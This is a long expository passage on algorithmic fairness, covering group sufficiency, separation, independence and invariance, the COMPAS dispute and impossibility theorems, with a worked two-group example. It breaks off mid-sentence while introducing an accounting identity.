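# Group sufficiency, invariance, and testing whether a classifier ignores group membership

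## Groups, environments and the three statistical fairness criteria

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case to predict an outcome that nobody has observed yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether police will rearrest a released defendant. Group sufficiency requires that cases with the same score from the classifier have the outcome equally often in every demographic group. Invariance requires that a rule that works in one population, such as one hospital's patients, also work in another. The two requirements have almost the same formula, but they can call for opposite classifiers when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

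Group membership can predict the outcome in training data, for example when most of the positive cases come from one group. A classifier that uses group membership may then make fewer mistakes on that data than one that does not, so a developer who trains for accuracy may unintentionally produce a classifier that uses it. The developer has to decide what to require of the classifier, and an outside auditor needs a way to check whether it meets that requirement.

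Deleting the group column often achieves little, because other features can together reveal group membership. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of browsing histories, where one visit to a website is weak evidence of a person's gender but a long list of visits can be strong evidence. An auditor might instead look for group information inside the trained model. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, note that researchers can recover patients' demographics from medical imaging models that were not trained to predict them. They also argue that this does not show that the models use the information. If a disease looks different in men and women, a model that encodes only the signs of disease will still contain information about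 sex.

A more direct check is to run the classifier on a population where the link between group and outcome is weaker or reversed, and measure how its accuracy changes. How much this test can reveal depends on how some terms are defined.

### Scores, decisions and errors

X denotes the features that a classifier receives about a person, Y the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and G the person's group. X may contain G itself, or other features that reveal G. The classifier computes a score S = f(X), and the decision D is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of people for whom D equals Y. When a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the most accurate decision is to predict Y=1 exactly when P(Y=1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the features, exceeds one half.

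Accuracy lumps all mistakes together, and the disputes about fairness mostly concern who suffers which kind. Four further quantities separate them, each computed within a group:

- The base rate, P(Y=1), is the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs.
- The true positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=1), is the share of actual positives that the classifier catches.
- The false positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=0), is the share of actual negatives that it flags by mistake.
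- The positive predictive value, P(Y=1 | D=1), is the share of flagged people who turn out positive. (Its mirror image, the negative predictive value, is the share of unflagged people who turn out negative.)

The error rates start from what actually happened and ask what the classifier predicted. Predictive value starts from the prediction and asks what happened. Much of the best-known quarrel in this field comes down to that difference. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants made by the company Northpointe, and objected that it wrongly flagged black defendants who did not reoffend almost twice as often as their white counterparts. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward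 County, Florida, bear out ProPublica's claim and come close to bearing out Northpointe's:

| Quantity | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new offence within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged as higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 71.2% |

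The two kinds of quantity are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified". The correct figure for black defendants whom COMPAS flagged as higher risk is 37% (805 of 2,174). The 45% is the share flagged among black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795).

The base rate ties the two kinds of quantity together. If π is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

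PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

So a classifier can keep both of its error rates and still lose predictive value when positive cases become rarer. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the positive predictive value is 80% in a group where half the people are positive, and about 31% in a group where a tenth are. The COMPAS figures include an example of this effect. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high, but the mistake hardly affects the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica complained about.

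### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. *Classification* reduces them to three basic ones, each of which requires some quantity to be equal across groups. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a bar (|) means "among people who share the same value of".

**Independence** requires S ⊥ G, which means the score has the same distribution in every group. For decisions, the classifier must flag or accept the same share of each group. Independence addresses the complaint that members of one group get fewer loans or jobs than everyone else. The definition doesn't use the true outcome, so a company can satisfy it by picking carefully among applicants from one group and at random among applicants from another, as long as it hires the same share of both. The group chosen at random will then do worse on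 the job and acquire a bad record through no fault of its own.

**Separation** requires S ⊥ G | Y, which means that among people with the same true outcome, the score has the same distribution in every group. For decisions, every group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, a condition also called equalized odds. Separation addresses the complaint of a defendant who would not have reoffended but had a higher chance of a false alarm because of his group.

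**Sufficiency**, or group sufficiency, requires Y ⊥ G | S, which means that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group. That is, P(Y=1 | S=s, G=1) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=0) for every score s that occurs in both groups. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, describe this in terms of information: once a person's score is known, learning their group adds nothing to the prediction. A judge or lender can therefore read a given score the same way for every group. Calibration by group also requires the shared frequency to equal the score, so that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive.

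The statistician Andrew Gelman drew a similar distinction when he told ProPublica that COMPAS might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The gaps in the table are consistent with this. The COMPAS labels miss independence by 24 percentage points and separation by about 20 points on each error rate. The gaps in predictive values, which are what sufficiency compares for a yes-or-no label, are about 4 and 6 points.

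If a score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision that applies one threshold to everybody, but a sufficient score can produce decisions with unequal predictive values. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. In both groups, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of the outcome and a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance. Everyone above the threshold in the first group scores 0.9, while in the second group half of them score 0.9 and half score 0.6. Each score means the same thing in both groups, yet the positive predictive value is 90% in the first and 75% in the second. When someone reports that a system is or is not sufficient, it therefore helps to check whether they mean the score or the decision.

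Separation and sufficiency also depend on Y, which is only the recorded outcome. In ProPublica's analysis, "reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can satisfy either criterion perfectly for arrests and still violate it badly for crimes.

The three criteria remain the standard scheme, although *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that they are incompatible in many real settings. Two other limits matter more when testing whether a classifier uses group membership. First, all three criteria are properties of the joint distribution of score, outcome and group. An auditor can therefore check them from a table of those three columns, without opening the model, but can't tell from the table which features produced the score. A classifier that reads the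 group column and one that reads a perfect proxy for it can produce identical tables. Second, a joint distribution describes one population, so a score that satisfies a criterion in this year's data may violate it in next year's.

### Environments, shift and spurious features

An environment is a population or source of data with its own distribution. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give location, time and experimental conditions as examples of what can differ between environments. A distribution shift occurs when the data a classifier is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. Accuracy on the new data is called out-of-distribution accuracy.

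It matters which part of a distribution shifts and which part stays fixed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a hospital whose model was trained on 2019 data. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in another. Within each group, sick patients still have the same distribution of features as before, and so do healthy patients. In the paper's notation, P(X | Y, G) stays fixed while the base rates P(Y=1 | G) change, possibly by different amounts in different groups. A change in the relative sizes of the groups is a separate shift, which can happen with or without a change in base rates.

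Ordinary training takes no account of any of this. Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, chooses the f that makes the average loss on the n training examples as small as possible:

minimize (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the outcome was yᵢ. Any feature that lowers the average is welcome. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the danger with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can do well in training by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow at the beach.

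The landscape in this example is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the outcome in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the features into a core part and a spurious part. Among cases with the same outcome, the core part has the same distribution in training and test data, but the spurious part does not.

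Group membership can play the same role as the landscape. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, often used to train models to predict whether the person pictured has blond hair. It contains very few blond men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that models therefore typically learn to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair, which leads them to misclassify blond men.

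Group can predict the outcome without being a spurious feature. Parikh and colleagues mention breast cancer, which affects some men but very few. A screening model that ignored sex would discard a relationship that will still hold in other hospitals and in the next decade. Anyone who calls group spurious is making a claim about the range of populations in which the classifier has to work. They have to defend that claim for the case at hand, and the training data alone may not be enough to settle it.

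*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses "environments", "domains" and "groups" interchangeably. For some purposes this is harmless, since the mathematics allows men to be treated as one environment and women as another. But it can cause confusion when base rates shift, because the environments are then two populations, each containing both groups.

### The running example

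A small artificial case makes it possible to compare classifiers exactly. The training population contains two groups of equal size. In group 1, 90% of people have Y=1. In group 0, 10% do. There is also a signal T, which takes the value 1 or 0 and equals Y for 75% of people. It is right equally often in both groups and for both outcomes:

P(T=1 | Y=1, G=g) = 0.75 and P(T=1 | Y=0, G=g) = 0.25, for g = 0 and g = 1.

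One can think of T as a mediocre medical test that works equally well on everybody.

The reversed test population swaps the two base rates, so 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 have Y=1. Everything else stays the same, including the sizes of the groups and the reliability of T.

| Group and outcome | Share of training population | Share of reversed population | Share of the cell with T=1 (both populations) |
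|---|---|---|---|
| G=1, Y=1 | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| G=1, Y=0 | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| G=0, Y=1 | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| G=0, Y=0 | 45% | 5% | 25% |

Half of all people have Y=1 in both populations, so the change can't be detected from the overall frequency of the outcome. Group and outcome agree (both 1 or both 0) for 90% of people in training and for 10% after the reversal. This is an extreme case of the kind of shift that Asiaee and Aryan describe. T fits the formal definition of a core feature because its distribution given Y does not change. Group fits the definition of a spurious feature because, among people with Y=1, the share in group 1 drops from 90% to 10%.

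The pattern follows Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit indicates the correct label 75% of the time. The colour of the ink agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. Ink colour corresponds to group in the running example. However, the running example has a single training population, so its training data lack the variation that could show that the link between group and outcome is unstable.

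A classifier in this example may receive T, G or both. T and G have four possible combinations of values, so there are sixteen possible yes-or-no rules, few enough to check by hand.

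## Group sufficiency, and why ordinary training tends to produce it

Group sufficiency is the fairness criterion that a developer is most likely to meet by accident. A model trained only for accuracy, with plenty of data and informative features, tends to come close to satisfying it. Accurate models often do so by using information about group membership, so meeting the criterion doesn't show that a classifier ignores group membership.

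### Sufficiency, calibration and equal predictive values

COMPAS gives defendants scores from 1 to 10. These scores are not probabilities, so COMPAS can't be calibrated by group in the strict sense. It could still be sufficient, if defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in every group. A sufficient score becomes calibrated in every group if each value is replaced with the share of people at that value for whom the outcome occurs. The replacement is the same for everybody, so it doesn't require knowing anyone's group. If a score is not sufficient, no single conversion can calibrate it for all groups.

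Calibration in the population as a whole is a much weaker property. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, imagine 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend. The score is right on average. But if 81 of the 100 are men, and all 80 who reoffend are men, then the same score corresponds to a reoffending rate of about 99% for men and 0% for women.

A sufficient score can produce decisions with unequal predictive values, as the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5 showed. More troublingly, decisions can have equal predictive values while treating equally risky people differently. Suppose that half of the people flagged in one group have a risk of 0.9 and half have a risk of 0.6, while everyone flagged in the other group has a risk of 0.75. The positive predictive value is 75% in both groups. Yet the second group may contain people with a risk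 of 0.6 who are not flagged, although people with the same risk in the first group are. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, construct a similar case, in which coarse risk categories look calibrated although one group faces a lower threshold than the other.

### The sufficiency gap

Exact sufficiency is rare in real data, so it helps to measure how far a score falls short. Liu and colleagues define the sufficiency gap of a score f as

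suf(f) = E[ | E[Y | f(X)] − E[Y | f(X), G] | ].

For each person, we compare the frequency of the outcome among everyone with the same score to its frequency among those with the same score and the same group. The gap is the average absolute difference between these two frequencies across people. It is zero when the score is sufficient and is at most one half.

In the running example, consider a score that uses only the signal T. It is 0.75 when T=1 and 0.25 when T=0, which is correct for the training population as a whole. But among people with a score of 0.75, 96.4% of group 1 and only 25% of group 0 are positive. Positive cases are so rare in group 0 that most of its positive signals are false alarms. Group 1 supplies 70% of the people with this score, so the average difference between the score and the group's positive rate is 0.7 × 0.214 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. The lower score gives the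 same result by symmetry.

Liu and colleagues similarly define a separation gap, which compares the average score among people with the same outcome and group to the average among everyone with that outcome. The table gives both gaps in the training population for three scores. Each score is the best possible prediction from the information it uses.

| Information used | Values of the score | Sufficiency gap | Separation gap | Average squared error |
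|---|---|---|---|---|
| T only | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.188 |
| G only | 0.90, 0.10 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.090 |
| T and G | 0.964, 0.75, 0.25, 0.036 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.080 |

The score that ignores group has by far the largest sufficiency gap. The other two satisfy sufficiency somewhat trivially, because each of their values occurs in only one group, so no two people from different groups share a score. With richer features, the groups' scores overlap and sufficiency becomes a more informative criterion.

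### Why the most accurate score is sufficient

Let f*(x, g) = P(Y=1 | X=x, G=g), the best possible score for someone who knows both the features and the group. The people in group g for whom f* equals s may have different features, but each has probability s of the outcome, so a share s of them will have it. The same holds in every other group, so f* is calibrated by group and therefore sufficient.

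This argument doesn't require informative features. The best prediction from any summary of X together with group is sufficient, even if the summary discards almost all the information in X. In the extreme case, the score uses only G. Liu and colleagues call such a score pathological because it gives a lender or doctor no information about individuals beyond their group.

A trained model only approximates f*. The main theorem of Liu and colleagues limits how much sufficiency is lost in the approximation:

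suf(f) ≤ 4 · √( (L(f) − L*) / κ ).

Here L(f) is the average loss of f in the population, L* is the average loss of f*, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function (1 for squared error). The difference L(f) − L* is the excess risk, which for squared error equals the average squared distance between f and f*. If the excess risk is small, most people's scores are close to their true chances, so people who share a score have similar chances whatever their group.

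The bound is loose. The gap can't exceed one half, so for squared error the bound is informative only when the excess risk is below 1/64, or about 0.016. The score that uses only T has an excess risk of 0.107, which gives a bound of 1.31, while the actual gap is 0.30. Because the bound scales with the square root of the excess risk, a developer must cut the excess risk to a quarter to halve the bound. Liu and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case.

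They conclude that ordinary training is a simple way to achieve sufficiency if the class of models is rich enough, there is enough training data, and the available features approximately predict group. The third condition is the important one here. For squared error, the excess risk is the sum of three parts. More data shrinks the first, and a more flexible model shrinks the second. The third is the variation in f* among people who have identical features but belong to different groups, which neither more data nor a larger model can reduce. In the running example, this third part accounts for the whole excess risk of 0.107 when the model sees only T. If the model also sees the group column, the excess risk and the sufficiency gap both fall to zero.

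The third condition is strictly unnecessary if group adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known, but group often does add something. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that when a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the woman is usually less likely to commit a violent crime in the future. A risk score that ignores sex therefore tends to overestimate women's risk, and some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific tools for this reason. So a small sufficiency gap is not evidence that a classifier ignores group, and when group helps predict the outcome beyond what the other features explain, a small gap suggests that the classifier uses group.

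Accuracy has the opposite effect on separation. Liu and colleagues prove that

sep(f) ≥ C · Q − 2 · √( (L(f) − L*) / κ ),

where Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, and C is the share of the variance in the outcome that features and group together leave unexplained. As the excess risk shrinks, the separation gap is forced up towards C · Q. For the score that uses T and G, C is 0.321 and Q is 0.4. Their product is 0.129, exactly the separation gap in the table. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would make it zero, which is a first glimpse of a more general incompatibility between the two criteria.

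### What happens on real data

Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on two datasets. Adult has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset has seven features for each of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, and the model predicts who reoffended within two years. On Adult, the model was close to calibrated by sex and by race. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the 95% confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The model also came close to sufficiency for groups defined by age, education or working hours, and for combinations of race and sex.

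More training data and more features generally lowered the sufficiency gap along with the loss. The separation gap did not shrink with more data. For race in Broward County, it settled at about 0.05 while the sufficiency gap kept falling. For sex, the sufficiency gap started at about 0.03 and stayed there.

These results support the theory, though less strongly than they might seem to. Confidence intervals can overlap even when there are real differences, especially in parts of the score range that contain few people. Removing the sex column from Adult also removes little information about sex, because another column records whether a person is a husband or a wife. The experiment shows that a model can do without an explicit group variable, but the model may still use group information from other columns.

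The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because the bound on a group's gap contains a factor of 1/√p, where p is the group's share of the population. A model can have a low average loss and still be badly miscalibrated for a group that makes up 1% of the data. Shui, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups*, addressed this with a method that alternates between two steps. It fits a separate predictor to each subgroup, keeping it close to a shared predictor to prevent overfitting, and then moves the shared predictor closer to all the separate ones. They tested the method on reviews by 200 Amazon users, treating each user as a subgroup with 75 to 400 reviews. The sufficiency gap fell by about 3% compared with ordinary training, and accuracy fell slightly.

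### When the recorded outcome is biased

The recorded outcome is often a flawed measure of the one people care about, as when arrests are used to measure crime. When the flaws differ between groups, the data have label bias.

Suppose doctors miss a quarter of the sick patients in group A and record them as healthy, but make no mistakes in group B. A model trained on these records is calibrated to the recorded diagnoses in both groups, so 60% of the patients with a score of 0.6 have a recorded diagnosis. In group B, 60% of these patients are sick, but in group A the diagnosed patients are three quarters of the sick ones, so 0.6 / 0.75 = 80% are sick. A hospital that treats everyone with a score above 0.65 would turn away patients from group A who have an 80% chance of being sick, while treating patients from group B who have a 70% chance.

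Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, work this out for any number of outcome classes. They assume that errors in the records depend only on the true class and the group. A matrix M_g then describes how often group g's records turn each true class into each recorded class, and M is the average matrix for all groups. Let r_g be the recorded class frequencies at a given score within group g, and r the frequencies for everyone at that score. Their theorem states that the group's sufficiency gap for the true outcome is the average size of

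M_g⁻¹ (r_g − r) + (M_g⁻¹ − M⁻¹) r.

The first term comes from differences in recorded outcomes between the group and everyone else. It is zero if the model is sufficient for the records. The second term comes from differences between groups in how their records are wrong, and making the model fairer on the recorded data doesn't remove it. If the records are equally unreliable in every group, the second term is zero, and a model that is sufficient for the records is also sufficient for the true outcomes.

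The formula is not always exact, because the average matrix may not describe the errors at each score. In the medical case, with equal numbers of patients from the two groups, the formula gives 69% as the overall share of sick patients at a score of 0.6, when the true share is 70%. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because each group's own matrix recovers that group's true rate.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the gap by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty estimates the conditional mutual information between outcome and group given the score, which measures how much knowing a person's group would improve a prediction based on the score. This quantity is zero exactly when the score is sufficient. They estimate it by training two small auxiliary predictors, one given only the score and the other given both the score and the group, and they use the matrices M_g to correct for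 the errors in the records. The penalty grows with the second predictor's advantage over the first.

They tested the method on eight datasets of tables, images and text, four with artificial label errors and four with real ones. It reduced the sufficiency gap by up to 7.2% with no significant loss of overall accuracy. That figure is evidently in percentage points, because some relative reductions are far larger. On Adult with artificial errors, for example, the penalty cut a standard model's gap from 0.029 to 0.016, close to the 0.013 of a model trained on correct labels.

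But the results are uneven. With one loss function, the penalty raised the gap on an income dataset from 0.030 to 0.054. On data about law students, excluding the model that used correct labels, the trained model with the smallest gap ranked students worse than chance. The main results also rely on knowing the matrices M_g and having correct labels to choose among models. With estimated matrices, the penalty still generally reduced the gap but improved overall performance less. The method's central assumption fails if, for example, doctors miss mild cases more often than severe ones.

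### Whether fairness requires sufficiency

The usual moral argument for sufficiency is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Loi and Heitz illustrate this with Ann and Bob, two users of a film recommendation system who each read their score as the probability that they will enjoy a film. Watching a good film is worth +1, watching a bad one −1, and staying away 0, so both watch whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Bob will therefore sometimes watch films he should have skipped and skip films he should have watched. Men in general will be worse off than women, which Loi and Heitz argue is discrimination.

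Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women are equally likely to be wrongly advised to watch a film, but the men had a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women had a 40% chance. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average, and a woman by 0.2.

Loi and Heitz also describe a case in which they think fairness does not require sufficiency. A judge sorts defendants into high and low risk, and the only harm that counts is the imprisonment of people who would not have reoffended. They argue that if the error rates are equal, neither sex is worse off, even though the labels have different predictive values for men and women. The judge, however, assigns these labels by applying a different threshold for each sex to a score that is calibrated for both. The example therefore shows that a fair decision can violate sufficiency, but leaves open whether a fair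 score can.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar view by elimination. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm uses each label as its score and predicts heads if the score exceeds one half. This treats nobody unfairly on account of their room. In room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, half the people in each room get heads. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups can be violated in such a case.

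Passing this test does not make calibration a requirement. Hedden argues briefly for calibration on the grounds that if the same score were evidence of different things in different groups, people would be treated differently because of their group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. A reply to Hedden published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary in every case but argues that they may still be necessary for some widely used decision systems.

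Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that calibration gives a score the same meaning across groups. People belong to many groups. Suppose a score of 0.6 is calibrated for men and for women, but among women it corresponds to 80% for the younger half and 40% for the older half. Calibration by sex gives a judge no reason to think 60% is right for a young woman. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, since one can always define a group made up of the people the predictor gets wrong. The near-sufficiency that Liu and colleagues found across several attributes makes the problem less severe in practice, at least for large groups. A defender could also require calibration only for socially important groups, such as those defined by race and sex. That may be a sensible rule for audits, but a defender who adopts it gives up the claim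 that calibration determines what a score means for an individual.

Sufficiency does not guarantee fairness, even if fairness requires it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants, so it scores applicants by postal area alone and ignores income and credit history. If black and white applicants within each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. But if black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can turn nearly all of them away, including many who would have repaid. The practice resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods.

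Hedden can reply that he claimed only that calibration was necessary. Corbett-Davies and Goel offer more practical advice, to use all the available information to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. The bank fails that standard because it discards useful features, and it loses profit as a result. An auditor could detect this by training a better model on the full data, but not from the sufficiency gap.

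A score can also be sufficient for the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs, which understate the needs of patients on whom the health system spends less. Shui and colleagues report that black patients were at higher risk of severe illness than white patients with the same score, and that the system referred more white patients to specialist services. This does not seem to be a counterexample to sufficiency, because the score violated sufficiency for illness, the outcome that mattered. But an auditor can detect that violation only with data on illness. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard biased outcome data as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. They advise choosing outcomes that are less prone to bias, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug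 offences.

Finally, sufficiency can conflict with the requirement that a classifier ignore group membership. Hedden changes his example so that the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A classifier can calibrate its scores in both rooms only by basing them on the room. He allows that this may be a dilemma in which some unfairness is inevitable. If one of the two requirements has to go, he would give up blindness to group membership.

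## Why the fairness criteria cannot all hold at once

ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated separation, and Northpointe defended it on grounds close to sufficiency. When base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can satisfy both criteria, so no revision of COMPAS could have fully met both demands. Independence also conflicts with each of the other two. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, credit Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan with showing these pairwise incompatibilities, and trace such conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

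### The three pairwise conflicts

The proofs below assume that two groups have different base rates, π₁ and π₀, and that both outcomes occur in each group.

Independence and sufficiency conflict for every score, however accurate. Let r(s) be the share of people with score s for whom the outcome occurs. Sufficiency makes r(s) the same in both groups, so each group's base rate is the average of r(S) over its members. Independence gives both groups the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average. The base rates would then be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. For instance, a constant score satisfies independence but not sufficiency, because 90% of the people who receive it in group 1 of the running example are positive, compared with 10% in group 0.

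Independence and separation can hold together only if the score carries no information about the outcome. This proof requires a binary outcome. For any score s, let a be the share of positive people who receive it and b the share of negative people who do. Separation makes a and b the same in both groups, so the share of group g with score s is

π_g · a + (1 − π_g) · b = b + π_g · (a − b).

Independence requires this share to be the same for π₁ and π₀, which is possible only if a = b. This applies to every score, so positive and negative people receive each score equally often.

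The conflict between independence and separation can disappear when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose borrowers pay on time, pay late or default, and a lender flags all the defaulters, half of the late payers and nobody else. In one group the three outcomes are equally common. In the other, a quarter pay on time, half pay late and a quarter default. The lender flags half of each group, and flags people with the same outcome at the same rate in both groups. The decisions therefore satisfy both criteria and are still informative about the outcome. Parikh and colleagues extend the pairwise conflicts to models' internal representations, and state that this one also holds for outcomes with several values. The lending example contradicts that claim if separation means S ⊥ G | Y.

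The conflict between separation and sufficiency follows from Bayes' rule. Among people in group g with score s, the odds of the outcome are

π_g / (1 − π_g) × P(S=s | Y=1) / P(S=s | Y=0).

Separation makes the second factor the same in both groups, but the first factor differs because the base rates do. The odds therefore differ, and sufficiency fails. This argument needs only one score value that both positive and negative people receive, so the two criteria can hold together only if the score perfectly divides the positives from the negatives. The usual statement of the result makes the stronger assumption that every combination of group, score and outcome has positive probability, which ensures that the second factor is never zero or infinite.

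A score that uses only the signal T satisfies separation, but a positive signal means a 96.4% probability of the positive outcome in group 1 and 25% in group 0. The probabilities differ because the odds start at 9 to 1 in group 1 and 1 to 9 in group 0, and a positive signal triples the odds in both groups.

### Predictive values against error rates

For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict comes down to arithmetic. Rearranging the earlier formula for positive predictive value gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

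FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Suppose a classifier has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so the classifier correctly flags 300 of the 500 positives. For 70% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag about 129 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of about 0.26. The second group has a base rate of 0.3, so it correctly flags 180 of the 300 positives and must also flag about 77 of the 700 negatives, a false positive rate of about 0.11. Negatives in the group with the higher base rate are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged.

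Chouldechova's criterion, predictive parity, can hold alongside equal error rates in one exceptional case, when a classifier produces no false positives and identifies the same share of positives in every group. Its positive predictive value is then 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. But sufficiency for decisions also requires equal negative predictive values, and these still differ unless the classifier identifies every positive.

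A developer can respond to the identity by letting one of its quantities differ between groups. Chouldechova calculates what happens in Broward County if the true positive rates differ. If COMPAS had the same false positive rate and positive predictive value for black defendants as for white ones, it would miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%. Letting the predictive values differ instead, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases, reduces accuracy less. If COMPAS had the same error rates for black defendants as it has for white ones, it would miss 48% of the black defendants who reoffend, and its positive predictive value would be 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

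The gap in false positive rates has practical consequences when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label adds twelve months to a sentence, then among defendants who do not reoffend, black defendants serve on average 12 × (0.448 − 0.235) ≈ 2.6 months more than white defendants. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

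### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They combine calibration by group with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative people have the same average score in both groups.

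Their theorem states that a score can satisfy all three only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

Balance is weaker than separation. If all the positives in one group score 0.5, while half of those in the other score 0.2 and half score 0.8, the average scores are equal but the distributions differ. The theorem is stronger because it rules out even the weaker condition. Later accounts sometimes conflate the two conditions. For example, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) treats separation as equivalent to equal average scores.

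The proof is short. Let x be the average score of negative people and y the average score of positive people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − π₁) · x + π₁ · y = π₁ and (1 − π₀) · x + π₀ · y = π₀.

Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by π₁ − π₀ gives y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive person must score 1 and every negative person 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as an algorithm's.

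If the base rates are equal, a constant score equal to the shared base rate meets all three conditions. More informative scores may still fail. In Hedden's example of coins in two rooms, half the coins in each room land heads and the labels are calibrated, but the average label on the coins that land heads is 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B.

### How large the violations must be

An exact impossibility might matter little if a score could come very close to satisfying everything. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction, or the groups must have nearly equal base rates. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact formula for the size of the violations. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

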